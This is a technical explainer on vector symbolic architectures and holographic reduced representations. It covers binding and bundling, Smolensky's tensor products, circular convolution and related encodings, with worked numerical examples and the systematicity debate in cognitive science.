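# Vector symbolic architectures and holographic representations: storing many bound items in one vector

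## Why adding vectors loses structure

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) is a method for storing structured information, such as a sentence, list or tree, in one long vector of numbers. Each item gets its own vector, called a *hypervector*, with hundreds to tens of thousands of components, usually drawn at random. *Bundling* adds hypervectors together into a collection, while *binding* combines two hypervectors into a new one that stands for the pair. Both operations return a vector of the same size as their inputs, so the output of one step can be the input to the next, and a sentence takes up no more room than a word.

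The approach grew out of cognitive science in the late 1980s and 1990s, when researchers wanted to know how a brain, or a brain-like network of simple units, could handle grammar and logic. Engineers later used it in machine learning and unconventional computer hardware, often under the name hyperdimensional computing. It has since become a hypothesis about large language models, which also hold sentences in long vectors, in a format nobody designed.

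Bundling is ordinary addition, and addition already does a surprising amount. The need for binding comes from one thing that addition cannot do.

### Vectors and their similarity

A vector is an ordered list of N numbers, and N is its dimension. Two vectors of the same dimension add entry by entry. To compare vectors **a** and **b**, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. The result is the dot product:

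**a** · **b** = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

The dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Dividing by both lengths, where the length of **a** is |**a**| = √(**a** · **a**), leaves only the direction:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8.

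Two random vectors in ten thousand dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, whereas two random arrows on a sheet of paper often point in roughly similar directions. Suppose **a** and **b** each have N entries, chosen independently to be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each vector has length √N, so their cosine is the sum of the N products aᵢbᵢ, divided by N. Each product is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The products are independent, so their sum has variance N, and dividing by N reduces the variance to 1/N. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√N, which is 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.01 at N = 10,000. At N = 10,000, fewer than one pair in a million has a cosine as far from zero as 0.05.

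Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, show the effect with 2,000 random vectors, whose pairwise cosines form a bell curve around zero that narrows as the dimension rises. They also stress that although a space of N dimensions has room for only N directions at exact right angles, the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with N. If you draw ten billion random vectors of 10,000 entries each, a standard bound on sums of coin flips puts the chance that no two have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 at about 98 percent or better. A designer who needs a vector for a new word can therefore generate one by coin flips, without checking it against the vectors already in use.

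Randomness also spreads the information evenly. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, notes that any subset of the components represents the same thing as the entire vector, only less precisely, and says this is what "holographic" means in the field. Discarding three quarters of a 10,000-entry vector raises the typical size of the cosine between unrelated vectors from 0.01 to 0.02, which hardly matters.

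### What a sum keeps and what it drops

The sum of three random hypervectors, for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, has a cosine of about 0.58 (1/√3) with each of the three and near 0 with the vector for any other word. Comparing the sum with the vector for *dogs* therefore shows whether *dogs* is in it. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes this as recognition without recall, meaning that the sum can be used to check a candidate item but does not give the items back on its own.

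What the sum lacks is arrangement. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two numbers per word. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5], and so is *jump dogs*. With three words the loss becomes serious:

**cats** + **chase** + **dogs** = **dogs** + **chase** + **cats**

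The two sentences describe different events but have identical vectors. Adding dimensions does not help, because the sums are equal no matter which vectors represent the words. Addition also gives 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4, and "if P then Q" the same vector as "if Q then P".

Besides word order, addition loses which features belong to the same object. Adding the features of a red square and a blue circle gives **red** + **square** + **blue** + **circle**. A blue square and a red circle give the same sum, so it does not show which colour goes with which shape. Grouping the features by object does not help, because (**red** + **square**) + (**blue** + **circle**) equals (**blue** + **square**) + (**red** + **circle**).

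Cognitive scientists call the problem of how a brain or artificial network can mark which pieces of information belong together the *binding problem*. The red-and-blue version comes from research on vision, but language makes heavier demands. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler took a linguist's full analysis of the sentence "The little star's beside a big star", covering sound, syntax, meaning and spatial layout, and counted roughly 130 elements with 160 relations among them. A listener must put these together, possibly in an entirely new combination, in the time it takes to hear the sentence.

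One early proposal used timing to pair features. The neurons for *red* and *square* would fire together, and those for *blue* and *circle* would fire together at a different moment. Kleyko and colleagues doubt that this scales, because nested structures would need many time steps and elaborate coordination, and timing patterns cannot be stored directly in long-term memory. VSAs instead encode the pairing in the vector itself.

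### Roles and fillers

The simplest fix, which works for a single clause, is to give each word a separate vector for each position it can occupy. *Cats chase dogs* becomes **cats-as-subject** + **chase-as-verb** + **dogs-as-object**, which differs from the vector for *dogs chase cats*.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn showed that a set of features can fail to record which features belong together. Someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. Someone who believes that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same six. Adding features such as "John as the agent of a loving of Mary" would distinguish the two, but there would then be about as many primitive features as sentences in the language. Fodor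 and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

The common solution starts from the same intuition but splits each feature into a *role* and a *filler*. A role is a position in a structure, such as "subject", and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as "cats". Each role and each filler has its own vector, and one fixed rule computes the vector for any pairing. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, a system stores 50,020 vectors instead of a million, and the rule also applies to pairings that have never occurred before.

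Smolensky (1990) formalized the idea in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. A role decomposition turns a structure into a set of filler/role pairs. If rᵢ is the role "i-th position in the string", the string *aba* becomes {a/r₁, b/r₂, a/r₃}. Smolensky also considers roles of the form "has x on its left and y on its right", which tag each letter of *aba* with its neighbours. Some decompositions lose information before any vectors are involved. Under the neighbour scheme, the strings *aaa* and *aaaa* produce the same set of pairs, so they cannot be distinguished in any later step.

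Once a structure is a set of pairs, addition stops being a defect. The pairs have no order among themselves, since "*a* is first and *b* is second" means the same as "*b* is second and *a* is first". Smolensky points out that a conjunction of this kind needs an operation that ignores order and grouping, which is exactly how addition behaves. Write **f** ∘ **r** for the vector that represents filler f in role r. Then

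**cats** ∘ **subject** + **chase** ∘ **verb** + **dogs** ∘ **object**

differs from the vector for the reversed sentence, provided that the operation ∘ gives different pairs sufficiently different vectors.

Roles do not rescue every sum, though. Give the coloured shapes the obvious roles, colour and shape, and the scene becomes

**red** ∘ **colour** + **square** ∘ **shape** + **blue** ∘ **colour** + **circle** ∘ **shape**

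which is once again identical for the blue square and the red circle. Smolensky proves the general point with four two-letter strings. Under positional roles, the vectors for *ax* and *by* add up to the same total as those for *bx* and *ay*, because both totals contain a and b in first position and x and y in second. No choice of binding operation can prevent this. The pairing has to reach the level at which the confusion arises, and here that means the object. Binding colour directly to shape, as in **red** ∘ **square** + **blue** ∘ **circle**, separates the two scenes. So does binding everything known about each object to a vector that stands for that object alone, which is the remedy Gayler adopts for telling a little star and a red star from one little red star. Fodor and Pylyshyn's John and Bill need the same treatment, with one vector for each clause.

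### From a challenge to a field

The argument about John and Bill was part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's larger case against *connectionism*, which models the mind as a network of simple units. In the 1980s, connectionism was gaining ground on the older view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, but it would be an accident in a network whose states have no parts. They granted that a network could implement a symbol system, as transistors do, but held that a theory of the network would then explain only the hardware, and that explaining the psychology would still require symbols.

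Smolensky developed tensor products in response to the critique. He presented the method at a conference in 1987, before the critique reached print, and published the full account in 1990. The method binds a filler to a role by taking their outer product, the table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. This showed that a vector could, in principle, have recoverable constituents. But binding two n-entry vectors produces n² entries, and the size grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Gayler called the method "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

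Plate removed this growth with holographic reduced representations, first published in 1991. They bind by circular convolution, which compresses the n² products back into n numbers but adds some noise to what is retrieved. During the same decade, Pentti Kanerva, Ross Gayler and a group around Ernst Kussul and Dmitri Rachkovskij developed related schemes with different kinds of vectors and different binding rules. The family had no common name until 2003, when Gayler coined "vector symbolic architectures" in his reply to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had complained that neural network models could not explain how brains combine words. *Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009), a tutorial built around 10,000-bit vectors, gave the family its other name and introduced the word "hypervector".

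The debate over systematicity continued. According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper tended to answer either that specialised networks can be more systematic than it claimed or that people are less so. Large language models have changed the debate because they show little of the piecemeal understanding that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, even though their designers gave them no explicit operation for binding roles to fillers. About two thirds of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training text.

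### What a transformer does with a sentence

Nearly all of these models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or other symbols, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

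Within a layer, *attention* moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes a weight for every position it may draw on (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones). Each weight is computed from the dot product of a "query" vector at the reading position and a "key" vector at the position being read. The model then takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors computed from those same positions. The rest of the layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

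Networks of this kind also show *learned superposition*, meaning that they store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Training sets those directions, whereas a VSA's designer would draw them at random.

A transformer therefore adds vectors throughout, both in the residual stream and inside attention, and a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*. Designers supply information about position, which makes it possible to distinguish the two sentences but does not determine how the model represents who chases whom. Attention weights link words to one another, and in trained models these links partly match grammatical relations. But Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues point out in *Neurocompositional computing* that the links are available only within the layer that uses them. Later layers must therefore get any information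 about who chases whom from the vectors.

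## Binding with tensor products

Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) keeps every product of a filler entry with a role entry. This makes its representations the largest of any binding scheme, but also the easiest to analyse, because we can say exactly when a filler will be recovered intact.

### The definition

Take a filler vector **f** with d_f entries and a role vector **r** with d_r entries, both written as columns. Their outer product **f** **r**ᵀ, where the raised T turns the column **r** into a row, is a table with d_f rows and d_r columns. The number in row j and column k is the j-th entry of **f** times the k-th entry of **r**. The TPR of a structure is the sum of these tables, one for each filler/role pair:

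T = **f**₁ **r**₁ᵀ + **f**₂ **r**₂ᵀ + … = Σᵢ **f**ᵢ **r**ᵢᵀ

Here i indexes the pairs, **r**ᵢ is the vector for the i-th role, and **f**ᵢ is the vector for whatever fills that role. Many authors write **f** ⊗ **r** for the same product. T is a table, but laying its rows end to end gives an ordinary vector with d_f × d_r entries.

A small example has two roles, **r**₁ = (1, 0) and **r**₂ = (1, 1), holding the fillers **A** = (1, 2) and **B** = (3, 1):

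```
A r₁ᵀ = | 1  0 |     B r₂ᵀ = | 3  3 |     T = | 4  3 |
        | 2  0 |             | 1  1 |         | 3  1 |
```

The dot product of two bound pairs is the product of the separate dot products: (**f** ⊗ **r**) · (**g** ⊗ **s**) = (**f** · **g**)(**r** · **s**). If the vectors for *subject* and *object* are orthogonal, then *dogs* as subject is orthogonal to *dogs* as object. When the roles are orthogonal and have length 1, the dot product of two whole structures is the sum, over all roles, of the dot products of their fillers. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, use this sum to test whether two structures match perfectly.

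### Getting a filler back

To unbind, multiply T by some vector **u**. Each table **f**ᵢ **r**ᵢᵀ turns into the filler **f**ᵢ times a single number, the dot product of its role with **u**:

T**u** = Σᵢ (**r**ᵢ · **u**) **f**ᵢ

The result is always a weighted sum of the fillers. Retrieving one filler exactly requires a **u** that gives it a weight of 1 and every other filler a weight of 0.

If the roles are *orthonormal*, meaning that each has length 1 and is orthogonal to the rest, the role vector itself retrieves its filler, and T**r**ⱼ = **f**ⱼ. The simplest orthonormal roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which put **A** in the first column of T and **B** in the second, like two registers in a computer. The roles (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are also orthonormal, but they produce a table with rows (−1.8, 2.6) and (0.4, 2.2), in which every number depends on both fillers. Multiplying that table by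 (0.6, 0.8) still gives (1, 2), which is **A**, so exact retrieval does not require storing the fillers in separate places.

Fillers can be recovered exactly whenever the roles are *linearly independent*, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, even if the roles are not at right angles. Every such set has *dual vectors*. Each role **r**ᵢ has a dual vector **u**ᵢ whose dot product with **r**ᵢ is 1 and with every other role is 0. In the example, the dual vector (x, y) for **r**₁ must satisfy x = 1 and x + y = 0, so it is (1, −1). Multiplying T by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is exactly **A**. The dual vector for **r**₂ is (0, 1), and multiplying T by it gives **B**.

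Dual vectors have two drawbacks. Each dual vector depends on the entire set of roles, so adding a role can change all of them. They also grow long when roles are nearly parallel. If **r**₂ were (1, 0.1), the dual vector for **r**₁ would be (1, −10), and using it to unbind would multiply any error in the second column of T by ten.

The alternative is to multiply by the role vector even though the roles are not orthogonal. Then the other fillers leak in. In the example, T**r**₁ = (4, 3), which is **A** + **B**. The unwanted part is *crosstalk*, noise in a retrieved item caused by the other items stored with it. Smolensky shows that the strength of filler j relative to the correct filler i is

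(**r**ⱼ · **r**ᵢ) / |**r**ᵢ|² = cos θ × |**r**ⱼ| / |**r**ᵢ|

where θ is the angle between the two roles. Here the angle is 45 degrees and **r**₂ is √2 times as long as **r**₁, so **B** intrudes at full strength. Replacing the noisy result with the most similar known filler, a step known as *cleanup*, makes matters worse in this case: (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.95 with **B** and only 0.89 with **A**, so cleanup returns the wrong item. Unbinding the second role gives a milder error. After division by |**r**₂|² = 2, the result is **B** plus half of **A**.

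Crosstalk becomes unavoidable once there are more roles than role dimensions, because d_r dimensions have room for only d_r linearly independent vectors. Smolensky calculates that, for random roles of length 1, the average intrusion from one other pair is about √(2/(π(d_r − 1))), or 0.08 with 100 role dimensions and 0.008 with 10,000. If the intrusions added up without cancelling, they would equal the correct filler in strength at about 13 pairs and 126 pairs respectively. These counts are pessimistic because intrusions of opposite sign do cancel. Unlike a machine with n registers, which has no place for item n + 1, a TPR can store additional items, but each one makes all retrieval a little less accurate.

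Roles and fillers enter the tensor product in the same way, so a filler can also retrieve its role. With orthonormal fillers, querying the TPR of the string *aba* with *a* gives **r**₁ + **r**₃, the sum of the role vectors for the two positions where *a* occurs. Adding (**f**_new − T**u**ᵢ) **r**ᵢᵀ to T replaces one filler without disturbing the others, because it subtracts the old filler, T**u**ᵢ, and adds the new one in the same role. Replacing **A** with **B** in the example changes the rows of T to (6, 3) and (2, 1), and both dual vectors then retrieve **B**.

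T can also be read as a table of connection strengths. Suppose a network has one set of units for roles and another for fillers, and each connection grows by the product of the activities at its two ends. This is Hebbian learning, a standard model of how associations form. After one presentation of each pair, the connection strengths are exactly T. Smolensky points out that unbinding with the role vector is then the same as recall from an associative memory, including the crosstalk. An error-correcting learning rule removes the crosstalk whenever the roles are linearly independent. However, it requires repeated presentations of the whole set of pairs, while a new pair can be added to the Hebbian sum at any time.

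### The cost of nesting

Binding a word vector with d_f entries to a role vector with d_r entries produces a table of d_f × d_r numbers. With 1,000 entries per word and 20 orthonormal roles of 20 entries each, the table has 20,000 numbers. Storing more pairs doesn't enlarge it, because each new pair's table is added to it entry by entry.

Nesting makes the representation grow exponentially. In *dogs know that cats chase mice*, the object of *know* is a clause, which is already a table of 20,000 numbers. Binding it to the role *object* multiplies each of those numbers by every entry of the role vector, which produces 400,000 numbers. A clause inside that clause needs 8 million, and the next one needs 160 million. In general, k levels of binding take d_f × d_r^k numbers. Because *dogs* ⊗ *subject* has 20,000 entries and the embedded clause bound to its role has 400,000, the two also cannot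 be added directly.

Products of three or more vectors stay manageable in size when the vectors are short. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes each square of an Othello board by a product of a row vector, a column vector and a vector for the colour of the piece. These vectors have eight, eight and two entries, so the whole board fits into 128 numbers. Products of vectors for words and grammatical roles do not stay this small when the structure is deeply nested.

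### Recursion without growing tables

Smolensky handles recursive structures by not binding tables to roles at all. Every position in the complete tree gets its own role vector, and only single words or symbols occupy these positions. Take the tree [*cats* [*chase* *dogs*]], and name each position by the path from the top, with L for left and R for right. The representation is

**cats** ⊗ **r**_L + **chase** ⊗ **r**_RL + **dogs** ⊗ **r**_RR

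A linear map can extract the right branch by deleting the first R from every path that starts with R and sending every other role to zero. *Cats* disappears, **r**_RL becomes **r**_L, and **r**_RR becomes **r**_R. This leaves **chase** ⊗ **r**_L + **dogs** ⊗ **r**_R, the representation of the tree [*chase* *dogs*]. Joining two trees means putting L in front of every path in the first tree and R in front of every path in the second, then adding the results.

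These maps correspond to *car*, *cdr* and *cons*, the operations that the programming language Lisp uses to build and take apart its data. Smolensky proves that each operation on trees has an exact counterpart on vectors. A network can carry out any of them with one layer of fixed connections, moving every word in the tree at once, however large the tree is. Unlike the nested tables, this representation puts trees and their subtrees in the same space, so the output of one operation can be the input to the next.

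However, the number of roles now grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. A tree with two branches at each node and ten levels below the top has 2,047 positions, and exact retrieval needs a linearly independent vector for each. With 1,000 entries per word, that comes to about two million numbers. For trees of unlimited depth, the proof uses a role space with infinitely many dimensions, which Smolensky regards as a tool for analysis, not a network that anyone could simulate. If the role space has fewer dimensions than the tree has positions, the role vectors overlap and crosstalk returns.

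Some models of the time dropped part of the table. David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for learning English past tenses coded each sound by three-way products of its features with those of its two neighbours, but left out many of the product units to save space. Smolensky ended the 1990 paper by listing the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units as an open problem and asking for an analysis of what is lost when some of them are removed. Plate's circular convolution is one way to address this growth.

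### The transformed version

A designer can lay out the table so that its rows and columns are easy to find. A trained network has no reason to. McCoy and colleagues therefore work with a *linearly transformed* TPR:

**E** = W(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

Here a matrix W multiplies the sum of products, written out as one long vector, and a constant vector **b** shifts the result. W can stretch and rotate the space and change the number of entries, so **E** can have whatever size the network uses.

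Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and a pair of letters is the list of its two values. Then CA is (3, 1), and the letters are easy to read off. If we multiply each pair by the matrix W with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), then add **b** = (5, −4), CA becomes (10, 2) and BA becomes (8, 1). The letters are now hard to recognize because each number mixes both positions and includes an arbitrary offset.

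The transformation preserves the relations between the encodings. Changing the first letter from B to C adds (2, 1) to the encoding whether the second letter is A or B. When it is B, for example, the encoding changes from (7, 4) to (9, 5). Each substitution adds its own fixed vector, whatever else is in the structure, because **b** cancels when one encoding is subtracted from another and W maps equal differences to equal differences. A reader who knows W and **b** can subtract **b**, undo W and unbind as before. A network can do the equivalent without separate steps, because its next layer also begins by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, and training can adjust both.

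This holds only if W maps different structures to different vectors. If **E** has fewer entries than the full table, W must map some different tables to the same vector. Exact retrieval then depends on whether any of those tables represent structures that actually occur.

### Are the constituents really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied to Smolensky that a network can explain systematicity only if its processes respond to the constituents of a representation, and that such a network merely implements a classical symbol system.

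Fodor and McLaughlin argued against tensor products on the grounds that only constituents that are present can have effects. When someone writes "Jack loves Jill", the word "Jack" is on the page, where a process can find it and act on it. But when a network holds the sum of bound pairs, the vector for *Jack* normally doesn't appear among the numbers. In the two-role example, **B** happens to be the second column of T, but **A** is neither a row nor a column. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that components missing in this way cannot cause anything.

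They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The same T with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) results from binding **A** and **B** to (1, 0) and (1, 1), or from binding (4, 3) and (3, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nothing in the four numbers favours either description. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that classical systems are in the same position. The string "Jack loves Jill" also divides into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and it counts as three words only for a machine whose wiring splits text at the spaces. Likewise, the connections of a tensor product network determine which roles it unbinds. This seems right, and it means that a vector has a definite set of parts only in combination with the network that reads it.

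McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, notes that Smolensky's own answer ran to sixty-seven pages. It distinguishes two levels of description, which Smolensky also set out in work on grammar. At the lower level, a mental representation is a pattern of activity spread over many units. At the higher level, the same pattern is a symbolic structure, with the fillers as its constituents. The constituents are real features of the pattern, and they explain why behaviour is systematic. But the exact laws that determine how one state leads to the next apply to the individual units, and no symbolic program reproduces them completely. On this view the network is more than an implementation of a classical program, because such a program, run on faultless hardware, fully describes what the machine will do.

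Fodor and McLaughlin were not persuaded by the appeal to levels. They observed that physics is more precise than chemistry, and that this is no defect in chemistry. Guarini replied that the imprecision Smolensky has in mind would remain even if every unit worked perfectly, so it is not a hardware problem.

The mathematics supports Smolensky's view that the fillers are present in T. With roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler has its own column and can be read directly. Rotating the roles to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) mixes both fillers in every column. Yet Smolensky shows that networks whose units only compute weighted sums behave identically in the two cases, apart from how they learn and how damage affects them. If the fillers have effects in the first network, it is hard to see why they would have none in the second. Replacing one filler in T also changes what the matching dual vector retrieves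 and leaves every other retrieved filler unchanged, which is strong evidence that the filler acts as a cause. The equivalence is no longer exact when units have nonlinear responses, so whether the argument holds for a realistic network has to be checked case by case.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other complaint, that a theory must make systematicity *necessary*, is harder to dismiss. They argued that a network could be wired to represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) only if it also represents bRa, but it could also be wired to represent aRb only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that they are criticising networks in general. A network that builds its representations by tensor products and addition handles any filler in any role by the same rule, so if it can represent aRb, it can also represent bRa. Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time would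 fare better than Smolensky's if the demand for necessity were sound. Others continued to side with Fodor and McLaughlin. For example, Tetzlaff's *Bee-ing There* (2006) extended the classical argument to honeybee navigation.

Guarini's reply works for a network designed to use tensor products. It may not hold for a network that has learned its own representations, because the general design of such networks doesn't require them to bind fillers to roles by a common rule.

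## Binding without increasing the vector's size

Other VSAs compute some or all of the N² products in the outer product but return only N numbers. Gayler describes them as applying a function to the elements of the outer product to reduce the result to the original size. The families differ mainly in which function they use.

This loses information, but retrieval rarely needs the exact numbers. Cleanup can recover the right item as long as the result is closer to it than to any other item in the *codebook*, the stored list of known vectors.

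### Circular convolution, step by step

Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRRs) bind with circular convolution, written ⊛ here. Number the entries of each vector from 0 to N − 1. The result **c** = **a** ⊛ **b** has the entries

c_j = Σ_k a_k b_(j−k)

where the index j − k wraps around, so that −1 means N − 1. Each c_j collects the products whose two indices add up to j, or to j + N. In the outer product these lie along a diagonal that leaves the table at one edge and re-enters at the opposite one. Take **a** = (1, 2, 3) and **b** = (2, 0, 1):

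```
            b₀ = 2   b₁ = 0   b₂ = 1
a₀ = 1         2        0        1
a₁ = 2         4        0        2
a₂ = 3         6        0        3

c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ = 2 + 2 + 0 = 4
c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂ = 0 + 4 + 3 = 7
c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀ = 1 + 0 + 6 = 7
```

Each of the nine products goes into exactly one of three sums. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) gives an equivalent method, which is to reverse the order of **b**, rotate it by j places, and take the dot product with **a**.

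Convolving **c** with **b*** gives an estimate of **a**. The vector **b*** has the same entries as **b** in reversed order, except that b₀ stays in place. Here **b*** = (2, 1, 0), and **c** ⊛ **b*** = (15, 18, 21). Dividing by 5, the squared length of **b**, gives (3, 3.6, 4.2). These entries rise in the same order as those of **a** = (1, 2, 3), but their values differ.

The error comes from **b** ⊛ **b***. Convolution is associative, so unbinding computes **a** ⊛ (**b** ⊛ **b***), which would return **a** if **b** ⊛ **b*** were (1, 0, 0), because convolving with (1, 0, 0) leaves any vector unchanged. In the example, **b** ⊛ **b*** is (5, 2, 2), or (1, 0.4, 0.4) after the division. HRRs use random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/N, which make the first entry of **b** ⊛ **b*** close to 1 and give the others a typical size of 1/√N. These other N − 1 entries are individually tiny, but together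 they produce noise about as long as the filler. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, put the noise's average squared length at 1 + 2/N times that of the filler.

Even with only one pair stored, the retrieved vector has a cosine of about 0.7 with the correct filler. At N = 1,000, its cosine with an unrelated item is typically about 0.03, so cleanup can easily identify the correct filler.

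### What the Fourier transform does to it

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of N numbers as a mixture of N waves. The coefficient for frequency f is

â_f = Σ_j a_j ω^(fj), with ω = e^(−2πi/N)

This is a complex number, with a magnitude (how much of the wave there is) and a phase (where the wave starts). Put the formula for c_j into this sum and split ω^(fj) into ω^(fk) × ω^(f(j−k)):

ĉ_f = Σ_j Σ_k a_k b_(j−k) ω^(fj) = (Σ_k a_k ω^(fk)) × (Σ_m b_m ω^(fm)) = â_f b̂_f

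Here m stands for j − k. The wrap-around doesn't change the result because ω^N = 1. Convolution therefore becomes componentwise multiplication, so each frequency of **c** depends only on the same frequency of **a** and **b**. We can check this in the example at frequency 0, where each vector's coefficient is the sum of its entries: 6 × 3 = 18 = 4 + 7 + 7.

Because convolving two vectors multiplies their Fourier coefficients, a fast Fourier transform can compute the convolution in about N log N steps instead of about N². The same property explains the unbinding error. Reversing the indices of **b** flips the sign of each coefficient's phase but keeps its magnitude, so unbinding multiplies each â_f by |b̂_f|². This makes the recovered vector too strong at frequencies where **b** is strong and too weak where **b** is weak.

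An exact inverse usually exists. For **b** = (2, 0, 1) it is (4, 1, −2)/9, and convolving (4, 7, 7) with it returns (1, 2, 3). But the exact inverse divides by b̂_f, which magnifies any noise in the vector when b̂_f is close to zero. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) note in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that Plate preferred the approximate inverse for this reason.

Another option is to choose vectors whose Fourier coefficients all have magnitude 1. *The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (2020), which uses HRR-style vectors to predict vehicle paths, calls a vector *unitary* if binding with it never changes another vector's length, which is an equivalent condition. For example, the vector (2, 2, −1)/3 is unitary. Convolving (1, 2, 3) with it gives (2, 1, 3), and convolving that with the reversed vector (2, −1, 2)/3 gives exactly (1, 2, 3).

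Fourier holographic reduced representations (FHRRs) make every vector unitary and drop the Fourier transform. An item is a list of N random phases. Binding adds phases and unbinding subtracts them, so 30° bound with 350° gives 20°, and subtracting 350° restores 30°. Bundling adds the complex numbers of length 1 that have these phases and keeps only the phase of each sum. Discarding the length makes bundling non-associative, as Plate noticed and *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (2021) repeats. Bundling 0° with 0° and then with 90° gives 45°, but bundling 0° with 90° first and then with the other 0° gives 22.5°.

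### Signs, bits, matrices and blocks

Multiply-Add-Permute (MAP), which Gayler introduced in 1998, uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds them by multiplying corresponding entries. This keeps only the main diagonal of the outer product. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding exactly.

Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes do the same with bits. Binding is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so 0110 XOR 0101 = 0011. A second XOR with 0101 restores 0110. If you write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes multiplication. Bundling is a majority vote at each position, with ties broken at random, and similarity is the share of positions at which two vectors agree. In a bundle of three bound pairs, the majority differs from a given pair at a position only when both other pairs differ from it, which happens a quarter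 of the time. Unbinding therefore returns a vector that agrees with the right filler in 75 percent of its bits, against 50 percent for an unrelated item.

Binary vectors are appealing because they can use cheap hardware, but bundling a stream of examples by majority vote requires a multi-bit counter for every component. *Hardware Optimizations of Dense Binary Hyperdimensional Computing* (Schmuck, Benini and Rahimi, 2018) replaces the counters with an approximate vote that updates a binary vector after each example.

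Matrix binding gives each role a matrix instead of a vector and multiplies the filler by it. In Matrix Binding of Additive Terms (MBAT), the matrix is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and its transpose undoes it exactly. A matrix for 10,000-entry vectors has 100 million entries, which makes storing one per role impractical. Schlegel and colleagues avoided this by shifting the rows and columns of a single random matrix by an amount computed from the role vector. Vector-derived transformation binding (VTB) builds the matrix from the role vector itself. It cuts the N entries into √N rows, stacks these into a small square matrix, and repeats that matrix down the diagonal of a large one. Unbinding with the transpose is only approximate in VTB.

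Sparse block codes divide the vector into equal blocks with a single 1 in each. With blocks of length 5, one item might have its 1s at positions 1, 4 and 2, and another at 3, 3 and 0. Binding adds the positions and wraps around at 5, which gives 4, 2 and 2. Subtracting one item's positions from the result, again wrapping around at 5, recovers the other item. This binding is equivalent to circular convolution within each block and to FHRR binding with phases restricted to five values. *CogSys* (2025), a hardware design for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, uses blockwise circular convolution as its general-purpose binding operation.

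| Family | Vector space | Bundling | Binding | Unbinding | Exact for one pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRR | Real numbers, mean 0, variance 1/N | Add, rescale to length 1 | c_j = Σ_k a_k b_(j−k) | Convolve with **b***, the index-reversed **b** | No, unless **b** is unitary |
| Fourier HRR | N phases | Add as complex numbers, keep the phases | Add phases | Subtract phases | Yes |
| Multiply-Add-Permute | +1s and −1s | Add, optionally keep only the signs | c_j = a_j b_j | Same as binding | Yes |
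| Binary Spatter Codes | Bits, half of them 1 on average | Majority vote, random ties | c_j = a_j XOR b_j | Same as binding | Yes |
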